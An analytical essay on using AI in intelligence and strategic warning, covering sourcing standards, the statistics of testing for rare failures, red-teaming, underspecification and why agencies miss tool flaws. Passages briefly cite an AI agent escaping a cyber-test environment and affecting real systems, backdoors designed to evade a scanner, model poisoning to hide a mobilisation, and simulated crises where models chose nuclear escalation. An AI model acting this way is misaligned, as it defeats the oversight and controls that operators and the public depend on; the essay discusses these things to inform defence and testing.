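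She would still have learned a good deal, because under these assumptions a second model contradicts the first model's error 70% of the time. Disagreement between models is therefore a useful and easily obtained warning of error. Their agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks, and she would get better evidence from a customs officer who opened one of the crates than from a fourth model.

### Sourcing standards

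The United States already has rules meant to preserve provenance. Intelligence Community Directive 206 requires analytic reports to cite their sources and describe the sources' quality. Directive 203 requires analysts to explain how uncertain they are and distinguish evidence from their own assumptions. It is not publicly known whether the report on the Chinese ship fell under these directives or complied with them. Officials told CNN that there is no single standard for checking AI-generated information before the military acts on it, and that different parts of the government use different tools and safety rules.

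The three senators want standards strict enough that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No standard can achieve that, just as existing standards have not eliminated human errors. The senators also criticised the Trump administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, a Biden-era policy on AI in national security, and for treating governance as an obstacle to adoption. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy aims to give AI tools to about three million military and civilian personnel. The argument for his approach is that rivals such as China will not wait, and that a rule that slows every report could itself delay a warning.

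A citation identifies a document but doesn't show that anyone opened it. A model formatting a report can add a correct reference to the manifest beside a claim that the manifest doesn't support. An official may even check a report less because it is properly cited. So a sourcing rule would need to require a record of where the original is, who compared the claim with it, and when. NGA's label for machine-generated products supplies another part of this record by listing the steps that software performed.

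Agencies could also require analysts to count the original sources behind a report instead of the documents it cites. A chatbot's answer would never count as a source, because it only processes what someone else collected. The watch list and the risk score in the invented sequel would both trace back to the same chatbot answer, and analysts would have to state that their conclusion rested on one reading of one manifest. Tracing origins can be slow when the sources belong to allies who protect them, as the Germans protected Curveball.

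Checking every report this way would use up much of the time that AI saves. It is far more practical for the few reports that could lead to the use of force. Before anyone boards a ship, for example, two people who did not write the report could read the manifest and ask an expert what the listed goods are for. A few hours' delay might let the ship get away, but in most cases a navy could follow it during the check.

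A date would have been more useful in the Minab record than a citation. The target database could have recorded when someone last confirmed that the building was in military use, and required a new check after a year. With 1,000 targets to strike in a day, commanders would then have had to either check the old entries or leave them off the list.

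## What testing can show about rare failures

Checks on a finished report catch errors one at a time. An agency would rather learn how often a system will fail, and on what, before installing it.

### Kinds and cases

Anticipating a failure can mean identifying a type of failure in advance, for example that a classifier trained on images of open flatcars may miss covered tanks. It can also mean predicting a specific case, for example that the classifier will miss certain tanks at certain rail yards next March and that the cabinet will rely on the result.

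Researchers already know most of the kinds of AI failure. They have published for years on brittle models, poisoned data, spoofed signals and over-trust, and circular reporting predates computers. The claim that AI failures are hard to predict is therefore plausible only for individual cases. Knowing the kind of failure is still very useful, because an agency can pay for a safeguard against a model missing covered tanks without knowing when the tanks will appear. But it can't afford to guard against everything, and a general warning that models may fail doesn't help it choose which safeguards to buy.

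The technical argument that testing can't predict individual failures has six premises. Strategic events are too rare to provide enough test cases. A clean test record only puts an upper limit on the failure rate, and that limit can still be high for a heavily used system. Even that limit assumes that the inputs in use resemble those in the test, but a rival can choose inputs that don't. Models with equal test scores can behave differently in use. Components that pass their tests separately can still fail when combined. Engineers also change the system after testing it.

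### Too few wars to test on

*Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) found no AI system that could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. One reason is the shortage of examples. Most conflict datasets hold dozens or hundreds of cases, and the researchers would like tens of thousands. They contrast this with weather forecasting, where even a cyclone is an extension of ordinary storms that forecasters have measured many times.

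This is less of a problem for the separate steps of a pipeline. Trains, ships and intercepted phone calls are common even though wars are rare, so an agency can test a classifier on thousands of vehicles. But it can't test in the same way whether the whole system will recognise what those vehicles together indicate.

The obvious method is backtesting, which means giving the system only the information available before a past event and asking it what will happen next. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe several ways this can reveal the answer. One is the choice of question. If a model is asked in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and it has the test date, it can infer that she did not, because otherwise nobody could mark the answer until 2026. Search engines can also reveal later events. A search for "wuhan" limited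 to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned pages about the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic. The outcome may also be in the model's training data, and telling the model to forget it doesn't reliably work, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026).

The leak is worst for the events that matter most here. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, measure a forecast's error as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If a model's honest error would have been b, and a memory of the outcome pulls its forecast a fraction w of the way towards the truth, then

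reduction in error = b × w × (2 − w)

If a model with no knowledge of the outcome would have given a 10% chance to an attack that did happen, its squared error would be 0.81. A half-memory of the outcome (w = 0.5) raises the forecast to 55% and cuts the error to 0.20. For an attack that everyone expected, with a forecast of 90% without leakage, the same half-memory cuts the error only from 0.01 to 0.0025. Leakage therefore improves a model's score most on outcomes that surprised people and that its training text covered well. Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war are clear examples.

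Zhang and Stadie propose checking backtests for leakage by comparing the model with a clean reference, such as an older model whose training ended before the events. The usual check, which compares a model's scores before and after its training cutoff, wrongly flagged four of five leading models on questions that none of them could have memorised.

Others build such models from scratch. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve small models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, and *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) goes back further. *Time Machine Experiments* describes Talkie, a model trained on text from before 1930, which one could ask about Japan's intentions in 1941 without worrying that it remembered the answer. But *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) notes that early cutoffs limit performance. An agency would therefore be testing a weaker model, with older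 knowledge, than the one it plans to use.

Researchers can also test models in invented crises. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an experiment in which five publicly available models played states in a simulated 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions. All five were prone to sudden escalation that followed no predictable pattern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were more common, but that most of the models took violent or nuclear actions in rare cases. It also cites a 2025 study with similar results for 12 newer models, in which better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

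These laboratory results concern models that make decisions, so they bear only indirectly on models that sort and summarise intelligence. They do show that repeated runs are useful, since a single run could easily miss a rare outlier. They can't show how often such outliers would occur in real crises, because the researchers wrote the scenarios. An agency could use the same method by feeding invented build-ups into a copy of its pipeline. This would show whether the pipeline recognises the attacks its own staff can imagine, which might help against a situational surprise but not a fundamental one.

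### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of items, independently each time. The chance that it passes n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 0.1% at 95% confidence, because any higher rate would produce 3,000 trials without a failure less than 5% of the time.

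| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Errors a day on 1,000,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | up to 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | up to 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | up to 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | up to 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. Lowering them takes a lot of labour, because someone has to determine the right answer for every trial. At two minutes an image, labelling three million images takes 100,000 hours, or about a year's work for 50 people. Wars are too rare for testing to set a low limit. A system that correctly warned of ten attacks out of ten could still miss 26% of future attacks.

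The rule comes from medicine, where researchers use it for side effects that nobody observed in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly anyone looked before treating a count of zero as reassuring. An agency's operating record offers little such reassurance, since nobody checks most of the items that triage discards. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes how a long run without disaster can also lead people to treat an unsafe practice as normal, as happened before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

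Testers don't have to wait for a rare failure to occur. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) begins by showing how much an ordinary test misses. The researchers put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

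Collecting 10,000 answers is slow, so Angell and colleagues used a shortcut called importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make bad answers common, then weighted each bad answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the altered one. If the altered model gives a certain bad answer 20% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time, each occurrence counts as 0.0005 of a failure. A hundred occurrences in 500 samples then add up to 0.05 failures, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the original model's rate. The researchers estimated real failure rates of about that size from 500 samples. They also applied the method to hallucination and sycophancy, which are more relevant to intelligence summaries than bomb recipes are.

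*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small test to predict risk in a much larger set of queries. The method estimates how likely each test query is to produce a bad answer, then fits a line to the ten riskiest to predict that likelihood for the riskiest query in the larger set. Forecasts for 90,000 queries from a test of 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the cases involving misuse. Because the line is fitted to only ten points, a forecast depends a good deal on which queries happened to be in the test.

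So the statistical limit is less strict than the rule of three suggests, at least for failures that a program can recognise. A program can detect that an answer explains how to make chlorine gas, but not, from a summary alone, that a trainload of artillery has been left out. To test for that, an agency would need documents for which it already knows what omission to look for. Importance sampling also requires access to a model's internals, which a company may not give its customers. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a query could change its risk by several orders of magnitude. They could still predict average and worst-case risk across new queries, but those predictions give failure rates and don't identify which answers will fail.

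### When a rival chooses the input

The rule of three holds only if the items in use come from the same source as the items in the test. If one natural image in 10,000 contains a pattern that makes a classifier fail, a test of 3,000 images has a 74% chance of including none of them. In ordinary use the classifier would fail on about 100 images in a million, which few agencies would mind. But a rival who discovers the pattern can paint it on all of its launchers. The classifier would then fail on every image of those launchers, even though its test results would still be accurate for other images.

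*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) likewise points out that a change in a language model's inputs, whether or not an attacker causes it, can make rare failures far more common. The newer forecasting methods are also vulnerable to this problem, because Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution and that people misusing the model don't adapt to it.

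A rival can also keep trying. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much assurance a clean test record gives against repeated attempts. It considers AI agents that might complete a dangerous task in several steps, which evaluators often test separately. Suppose an agent tries each of four steps ten times and never succeeds. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, evaluators can be 97.5% confident that its chance of finishing the whole task stays below 1% for at least 169 more attempts at single steps. If the agent instead keeps each step it has passed, the same test results support that conclusion for only ten more attempts.

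Roughly the same arithmetic should apply to a rival who has to get a deception past triage, fusion, a summary and an analyst. A rival who must start over whenever he is caught is in the first position, while one who rehearses against a copy of each stage, and moves on when something works, is closer to the second. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also note that applying test results to real use requires assuming that no step is ever easier in practice than it was in the test, which the test itself doesn't check.

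Red-teaming is the usual way to look for rare failures. Testers play the attacker and search for inputs that make the system fail, rather than sampling ordinary ones. Software can do much of the searching. Jones and colleagues had a language model write attempts to extract dangerous instructions, 100,000 at a time, and their forecasts can help testers decide which automated attacker should get more computing time.

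A red team can prove that a failure exists by finding it, but it can't prove that there are none, because its searches may miss failures that a rival's would find. The backdoor scanner, for example, worked on every ordinary backdoor but failed on every one that researchers designed to evade it. If a red team had tested it only on ordinary backdoors, its report that the scanner worked would have been honest but very misleading.

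Using two teams helps because the overlap in their findings gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses both have missed. If one team finds 20 weaknesses and another finds 15, with five in common, the second team found a quarter of the first team's list. If it also found a quarter of all the weaknesses, there are about 60, and the teams have found 30 of them. The real number is probably higher, since both teams miss the weaknesses that are hardest to find and people with similar training look in similar places. A manager can use the estimate to decide whether to keep searching. But the rival needs only one weakness, and she can't tell from the estimate which of the remaining ones he has found.

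### Equal scores, different models

Many settings of a network's internal numbers can fit the training data equally well, and which one training produces depends on accidents such as the random numbers it starts from. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. For example, two classifiers might score the same at detecting tanks on open flatcars, though one relies on the turret and the other on the tracks. If a tarpaulin covered the turret, only the classifier that relies on the tracks would still work.

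D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting point. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones.

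All 50 copies did terribly on pixelated images, so pixelation did more harm than chance differences between the copies. On a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, the copies averaged 25.9% and their scores hardly differed. But any two copies gave different labels to about half of those photographs, compared with about a quarter of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. In some of these disagreements, both labels were wrong. A tester could have forecast quite accurately how often a copy would fail on such pictures, but not which ones it would get wrong.

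The same study includes a medical example that is closer to the problem an agency faces when it starts buying pictures from a new satellite. Ten otherwise identical models for detecting eye disease differed from one another more on images from a type of camera absent from their training than on the standard test. Two models that gave similar confidence scores on images from familiar cameras diverged on images from the new one.

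D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check a model under specific conditions that will occur in use, followed by monitoring. Stress tests work well when somebody can name the condition. To catch failures under conditions nobody can name, an agency could run several copies of the model at once and send an analyst the images on which they disagree, since disagreement rose on the unfamiliar photographs. The analyst would have many extra images to review, because even with a larger and more accurate design, two copies disagreed on 9% of ordinary photographs and 25% of unusual ones. A classifier with two categories would produce fewer disagreements than one with over a hundred, but all the copies might still miss the same covered tanks.

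### Parts that fail together

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, meaning their parts affect one another in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled, meaning trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. He called these accidents "normal accidents" because they arise from the way the system ordinarily works, not because they happen often.

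An AI pipeline can fail even when every component works as specified. Suppose a classifier gives a blurred launcher a score of 0.55 and passes it on. The fusion software ignores detections below 0.6 because analysts complained about clutter. The language model then leaves out any sensor with no detections to report, because ministers want short summaries, and the minister reads that the valley is quiet. Testing the components separately wouldn't reveal this failure, and testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impossible. If each of five stages can be in ten conditions, checking them one at a time takes 50 tests, while checking every combination takes 100,000.

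Recent work on AI supports the idea, though more through classification and examples than measurement. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that failures in teams of people and AI rarely occur alone and can trigger one another. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) sorts failures into four levels: technical components, operating loops, the conduct of AI agents, and networks and governance. It gives the example of a set of cyber evaluations that failed at all four levels. An agent found a way out of the test environment, continued past the intended boundary, affected real systems, and exposed weak oversight of the test. In the Minab case, too, the officials say staff relied on software for a check that, according to its maker, it was not meant to perform. Testing the software alone would not have revealed this reliance.

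In warning, Perrow's argument applies more strongly to alerts and reports that software sends straight to senior readers than to an analyst who watches a border for three weeks. She has time to go back to the images, so her part of the system is loosely coupled. And some organisations, such as air traffic control, run complex and dangerous systems for years with very few disasters.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on systems safety, a branch of engineering that doesn't depend on predicting failures. Systems safety engineers identify the dangerous states that come before an accident, then redesign the system so that it either can't enter them or recovers if it does. For a warning pipeline, one such state is a reassuring summary based on incomplete coverage. Engineers could block any sentence that begins "no launchers" unless every site has a recent, readable image. That rule would have stopped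 some failures that nobody had foreseen in detail.

Agencies can also drill the whole chain, analysts included, by inserting a staged build-up and checking whether it leads to a warning. This catches interactions that separate tests miss. But full drills are slow and expensive, and ten successes in ten drills can only rule out failure rates above about 26% with 95% confidence, the same limit as for ten correctly predicted wars.

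### Testing a system that keeps changing

A test result applies only to the version tested. Paleka and colleagues point out that most companies don't alter a model's internal numbers after releasing a version, so the worry that a released version will change is often overstated. But a company or agency can change the instructions it gives the model at any time. They cite a report that the instructions for Anthropic's Claude included the fact that Donald Trump had been inaugurated as president in January 2025, although the model's stated knowledge cutoff was November 2024. A new line asking for shorter summaries could change what a model leaves out, and nobody would think of it as a new model.

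Agencies may also want their models to change. Balakrishnan and colleagues propose a set of warning models that engineers would continuously retrain. Retraining would help the models keep up with new equipment and tactics, but each round produces a new model, one of many that fit the data, so earlier test results don't fully apply to it.

An agency can recover much of this by running the new version alongside the old one before switching over. If they disagree on 500 of a day's million items, people can read all 500 in 17 hours and judge which version was right. The comparison won't find errors that both versions make. Releasing the new version to one office first would show how it performs on real work, but Jones and colleagues note that trial data of this kind can't correct for changes over time. For example, a trial during a quiet spring wouldn't show how the new version performs during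 a mobilisation.

Monitoring can work better if the agency plants known items in the stream. A fall in confirmed finds may mean only that the rival is less active. But if staff insert 20 launcher images a day, a classifier with a sensitivity of 60% should catch about 12. If it catches only two, they know the same day that the software is at fault. This would quickly expose a bad update or a failing sensor, but not a rival's new paint scheme, because the planted images would all show the old one.

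### What is peculiar to strategic warning

Most of these limits apply to any AI system with a heavy workload. A bank's fraud filter, for example, may have a clean record, but that proves little about rare failures, and another model trained the same way would have behaved differently. The filter also runs alongside software it was never tested with, and it will soon be updated. Fraudsters choose some of its inputs, as adversaries do in intelligence work.

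A thief who finds a gap in a bank's fraud filter uses it repeatedly, customers complain, and within weeks the bank has a thousand labelled examples to retrain on. But a state that finds a gap in a rival's warning system can leave it unused until the day it attacks. Of the problems with testing, only this shortage of events is mainly specific to strategic warning, but it makes all the others worse because it removes the feedback that lets a bank get by with imperfect tests.

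The claim that such failures are hard to predict is therefore strong for a deception that a rival saves for a single use, but much weaker for accidents. Nobody could have told the agency in the rail-yard case which week its neighbour would move the tanks. But if anyone had thought to run the test, an afternoon spent photographing a few of the agency's own tanks under freight covers would have shown that the classifier couldn't detect them.

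## Why analysts and agencies do not foresee these failures

Nobody ran that simple test in the rail-yard case, and better statistical methods would have made no difference. The reasons lie in how people imagine failure and what their superiors reward.

### Betts on inevitable failure

Long before AI arrived, Betts (1978) argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that no reorganisation of an intelligence service can prevent strategic failures, because evidence is ambiguous, judgement is ambivalent, and the reforms that follow one failure fade before the next. He regards many sources of error as dilemmas, in which a change that prevents one mistake tends to cause another. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American decision makers went wrong partly because they preferred the latest raw reports to finished analysis. Officials failed to foresee the October 1973 war largely because they disregarded warning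 signs that contradicted finished analysis. A rule favouring either raw reports or finished analysis would have helped in one crisis and done harm in the other.

Betts's footnotes list reforms proposed for Israel after 1973, including an intelligence adviser to the prime minister, stronger civilian agencies and a central evaluation unit. The United States had already tried a counterpart to each, yet American intelligence also failed in 1973.

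Betts puts most of the blame on leaders, who often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. An AI pipeline shifts some of that blame to detection, which Betts thought the smaller problem, because analysts can't offer a correct estimate if a classifier discards the images they need. His point about ambiguity then applies to the tool as well as the rival, since a lack of alerts may mean that nothing is happening at the border or that the classifier is broken. His point about reforms also applies, since an office that starts auditing discarded images after a scare and finds nothing for 200 days will struggle to justify the auditor's salary.

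Betts's claim that failures are inevitable applies to the long run, not to any particular crisis. If a service has a 5% chance of failing in each crisis, it has a 92% chance of at least one failure in 50 crises. Halving the rate lowers that only to 72%, which still looks close to inevitable, but it also cuts the expected number of failures from 2.5 to 1.25. A good test can therefore be worth its cost even if Betts is right.

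### Handel's paradox

Michael Handel described a paradox of risk. A defender thinks a very risky move is unlikely and so prepares less for it, which makes the move less risky.

Suppose a general can attack along a road or over a mountain pass. The defender always guards the road, where an attack has a 40% chance of success. Over the pass, the chance is 10% if it is guarded and 80% if it isn't. The defender decides that no sane general would use the pass, so he guards it only one day in ten. An attack there now has a 73% chance of success, which makes the reckless option better than the road. A defender who understood this could guard the pass six days in ten, cutting the chance to 38%, below the road's 40%. But he would have to take those troops from other positions, and there are usually many passes to guard.

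American intelligence analysts made a version of this mistake in 1962, when they thought that putting missiles in Cuba would be too reckless for Moscow. A model that learned from past cases could repeat it.

The paradox also applies to attacks on the warning system. By the rough odds given earlier, with nine conditions at 70% each, a plan to hide a mobilisation by poisoning a language model had about a 4% chance of working. If an agency concluded that no serious rival would try this and stopped testing its models for poisoning, the plan would have one fewer condition to meet, and its chance would rise to about 6%. If the agency's analysts also stopped opening the original posts, it would rise to 8%. The plan would still be a poor one, because most of the conditions are outside the agency's control. The success of camouflage aimed at a classifier, by contrast, depends largely on whether anyone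 looks at the images, so a defender who dismisses the idea could make it quite reliable.

### Imagining the machine as a person

CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013), a training aid for analysts, lists mirror-imaging among the barriers to early warning. Mirror-imaging means assuming that a foreign leader reasons as the analyst would. Analysts may make a similar assumption about software, especially when their agency calls it a "coworker". This is an inference from how people treat other people, not a measured finding about analysts, but human and machine errors do differ.

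An analyst who can handle hard cases can nearly always handle easy ones. She makes more mistakes when she is tired, and she often hesitates before making one. Managers have therefore learned to test a new analyst on difficult images, check her work more closely at the end of a long shift, and ask about anything she marked as doubtful. A classifier doesn't get tired, but it can fail on an image that a child would get right, and it may give the wrong answer a high confidence score. A manager who checks the blurred images and low scores, as she would with a person, could easily miss a whole class of clear images that the software gets wrong.

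Human analysts are also less likely than copies of one model to all make the same mistake. Suppose ten sites each have an analyst with a 20% chance of missing a covered tank. If their errors are independent, two of the ten will miss it on average, and the chance that all ten do is about one in ten million. If the sites instead use copies of one classifier, and there is a 20% chance that it can't recognise covered tanks at all, the average number of misses is the same, but the chance that every site misses is 20%. Real analysts share training and assumptions, so their errors aren't independent either, as in 1973. But an official who has spent a career working with human staff will still expect at least one site to notice.

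Some machine errors resemble human ones. A language model that invents an answer behaves rather like a student bluffing in an exam, so an experienced editor may catch the error. The comparison is less useful for identifying what a model leaves out.

### What secrecy hides

Someone in one office who discovers a flaw often can't tell the people who need to know. Ikani (2025) gives an example in *Beyond the Binary*, a study of how warnings succeed and fail. In 2014 Dutch intelligence got inside the network of Cozy Bear, a Russian hacking group. It informed the NSA in 2015, and the NSA told the FBI that summer. The group had broken into the systems of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), but when an FBI agent called the DNC, the switchboard put him through to a help desk. A DNC employee who later spoke to him doubted that he was from the FBI. The DNC did not cooperate fully until June 2016,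 and in July WikiLeaks published 20,000 emails. Ikani, drawing on the journalist David Sanger, attributes the public silence partly to the agencies' wish to keep their evidence classified.

An error by an AI tool could get lost in the same way. Suppose a flaw in a widely used model causes one noticeable incident a year at each of the 18 American intelligence agencies, and it takes three incidents before anyone suspects a common cause. An agency that sees only its own incidents would need three years to reach that point, while all 18 would need two months if they pooled their records. But the public learned of the false report about the Chinese ship from CNN's unnamed sources, not from an official notice.

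Agencies have good reason to keep the weaknesses of their AI systems secret. A memo stating that a classifier cannot detect tanks under freight covers would be valuable to an adversary, and each additional reader increases the risk of a leak. Removing the details makes a warning safer to circulate but may also make it useless.

Suppliers can also make it harder for agencies to learn of flaws in analytic tools. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief observes that the private companies building these tools have different incentives and risk tolerances from the US government. The article doesn't document what they withhold, but a company that learns of a flaw from one customer has a commercial reason not to tell the others. Agencies that buy a finished model may be unable to look for the flaw themselves.

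### Errors that leave no trace

Even an agency with no secrets from itself would hear about only some of its errors.

| What happened | What the agency learns |
|---|---|
| Alert, but nothing was there | The error, usually soon |
| Alert, and the rival attacked | That the warning was right |
| Alert, and the rival called off its attack | An apparent false alarm |
| No alert, and nothing was there | Nothing |
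| No alert, though the rival was preparing and then stopped | Nothing |
| No alert, and the rival attacked | The miss, too late |

If a rival tests a deception on an agency's working system and then does nothing more, the agency's records look the same as they would after an uneventful week.

The third row is also misleading. Betts quotes the historian Avi Shlaim's observation that a correct warning can end up looking false, because an attacker who has lost surprise may cancel. Suppose a system issues 16 warnings, ten of them about real plans to attack, and mobilisation deters six of those ten. The record will show four attacks and 12 false alarms, so the system will appear to have been right 25% of the time when it was right 63% of the time. Retraining it on that record will teach it to ignore the signs that allowed the government to prevent six attacks.

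Long periods of peace make matters worse, because an analyst who always predicts peace will usually be right. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who, from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming. He is supposed to have said, "I was only wrong twice." He would have been right about 96% of the time, and an agency that compared forecasters by accuracy alone would probably have promoted him even though he missed both world wars.

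### Why agencies hurry

In June 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, defended the agency's pace in a speech, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (Ratcliffe, 2026). He said that the agency would take "smart risks", experiment and correct course as it went. He argued that adversaries were working to steal American advances and that the country that makes best use of technology "will determine the global future". His strongest evidence for moving faster was that buying a new technology for the whole agency had taken as long as 24 months, followed by at least nine months of security assessment, and by then the product was out of date. He said that the CIA had made nearly 400 acquisitions in the previous six months. He wants most acquisitions finished within six months, but did not say how much of the security assessment would remain.

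The Pentagon had gone further in January. In its AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), it treats military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and asks staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment usually means that a model behaves as its makers and users intend.) Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, arguing that models are improving so quickly that one a few months old is already a handicap. He lists testing and certification, along with contracting and hiring rules, among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate where they slow fielding. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in law.

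Both men have a reasonable case. When a purchase takes three years, rivals may already have learned to fool the tools analysts receive, and the delay can cause a missed warning. Thirty days is also enough for some useful testing. At two minutes an image, six people can check 30,000 images in about a month, or 1,000 hours of work in total.

Both arguments rest on a weak assumption, that mistakes will come to light. Ratcliffe's officers can correct an error only if they notice it. Hegseth expects operators to report problems "within days not years", which should work well for false alarms, crashes and clumsy menus. But an operator can't report an image that the software never showed her. The strategy also directs that future funding depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their missions. A classifier that discards images of launchers without alerting anyone can do well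 on both measures until an attack occurs.

Short postings strengthen the incentive to approve tools early, even for careful officials. Suppose a tool has a 5% chance each year of causing a serious failure, and the official who approves it stays two years. She has about a 90% chance of leaving before any such failure occurs. Her superiors will see from every monthly report how much time the tool saves, while a failure, if it comes, will probably happen after she has left. If she delays the tool for a winter trial, the lost time will show up in the next report.

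### Warning about the tools

A specialist who suspects a flaw in an AI tool has to decide whether to raise it. Colleagues stop listening if she raises every doubt, but they take her silence to mean that the tool is safe.

David Elazar, the Israeli army's chief of staff in 1973, ran into the first problem. In May of that year, the Israeli command thought an attack was more likely than it later did in October, but no attack came. According to Handel, whom Betts cites, Elazar lost credibility because of the May alarm and complained that he could no longer argue effectively with intelligence officers. As a result, he could not persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right.

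Something similar happened in the European Union before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. The foreign ministers of Poland and Sweden, Radosław Sikorski and Carl Bildt, repeatedly warned their counterparts about Russian intentions. Ikani recounts that other officials regarded both as "Russia hawks" and discounted their warnings. Even among international relations scholars, only 14% of the 905 polled on the eve of the intervention expected it.

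Evidence from outside intelligence suggests that warning fatigue can kill. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* cites a National Weather Service review of the 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri, which found that frequent sirens had left many residents desensitised or complacent. The effect may be weaker in government because a minister, unlike a resident hearing a siren, can ask why an engineer is worried.

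Withholding doubtful warnings can be sensible and still do harm. Suppose a review team finds 100 doubtful cases a year in its agency's AI tools. Ten have a 50% chance of being serious flaws and the other 90 have a 6% chance, so about ten flaws are real. If the team warns about all 100, about 90% of the warnings will be false, and managers may act on only 30% of them, which would fix about three flaws. If it warns about only the ten most likely flaws, half the warnings will be right and managers might act on 80%, which would fix four. Sending fewer warnings therefore fixes slightly more flaws, but the other 90 cases contain about five real flaws that nobody outside the team has heard of, and the agency is likely to treat the tools involved as sound.

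A partial solution is to distinguish between finding no flaw and not having looked for one. The team could issue ten warnings along with a list of conditions in which nobody has tested each tool, such as snow, night or covered vehicles. Nobody would have to halt anything because of the list, so it shouldn't reduce the team's credibility the way a warning does.

An agency that loses credibility in one case can also be doubted in an unrelated one. American agencies gave a detailed and correct warning before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but France and Germany were unconvinced. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road. Ikani attributes the two countries' doubt largely to the false estimate on Iraqi weapons two decades earlier and the surprise at Kabul's fall in 2021. If allies come to associate American reports with chatbot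 errors, they could also disbelieve a sound warning that used AI.

### Seeing, persuading and acting

People tend to call all these episodes warning failures, which hides where each one went wrong. Ikani proposes grading a warning separately on three dimensions. The analytical dimension covers whether anyone understood the threat accurately and in time. The process dimension covers whether the warning reached the right people, and the political dimension covers whether they took it seriously and considered what to do. Each dimension has five grades, from full success to complete failure. Ikani applied the scheme to three cases, using 23 public records.

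| Case | Analytical | Process | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the United Kingdom | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success/failure |
| EU before the annexation of Crimea | Moderate success/failure | Near success | Significant failure |

The grades are one scholar's judgement. Another might grade the EU's process lower because its consulate in Crimea reported suspicious troop movements only in January and February 2014, shortly before the annexation. The scheme is still useful because the remedy depends on the kind of failure.

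In the rail-yard case, nobody knew that the classifier couldn't recognise covered tanks, so the agency needed a test. If an engineer had known and written a memo that never left her department, the agency would have needed a better way to pass on what its staff knew. If the director had read the memo and installed the software anyway because he had to show progress that month, neither a test nor a new reporting channel would have helped.

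The general kinds of AI failure are already known, so agencies mostly struggle to get warnings about them heard and acted on. With particular failures, the main difficulty is still foreseeing them.

In describing the process dimension, Ikani assumes that the warning is worth passing on. The report about the Chinese ship was false, but it moved quickly, in a familiar format, to people who took it seriously. Ikani notes that faster communication can leave analysts less time to assess a threat. An agency that uses AI to pass on warnings faster may therefore analyse them less well without noticing.

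### Reporting incidents and challenging assumptions

Many people who worry about missing feedback point to aviation. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and the aviation regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that a pilot reports promptly. Flying has become much safer since the system began, but the reporting system can't be the only reason, because aircraft and training have improved too.

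An intelligence version of aviation's near-miss reporting system could sit on a classified network, run by a body that neither buys nor builds the AI tools. It would suit errors that someone notices, such as a false cargo report that an officer catches before it goes out, and it might have revealed whether similar errors had occurred in other commands. It would do little about unseen misses, because an analyst does not know what the classifier discarded, whereas a pilot usually knows that she nearly hit something. Unlike in aviation, an enemy could also exploit the flaws described in the reports. The body could reduce that danger by telling most offices only what to change and sharing the reason with only a few people.

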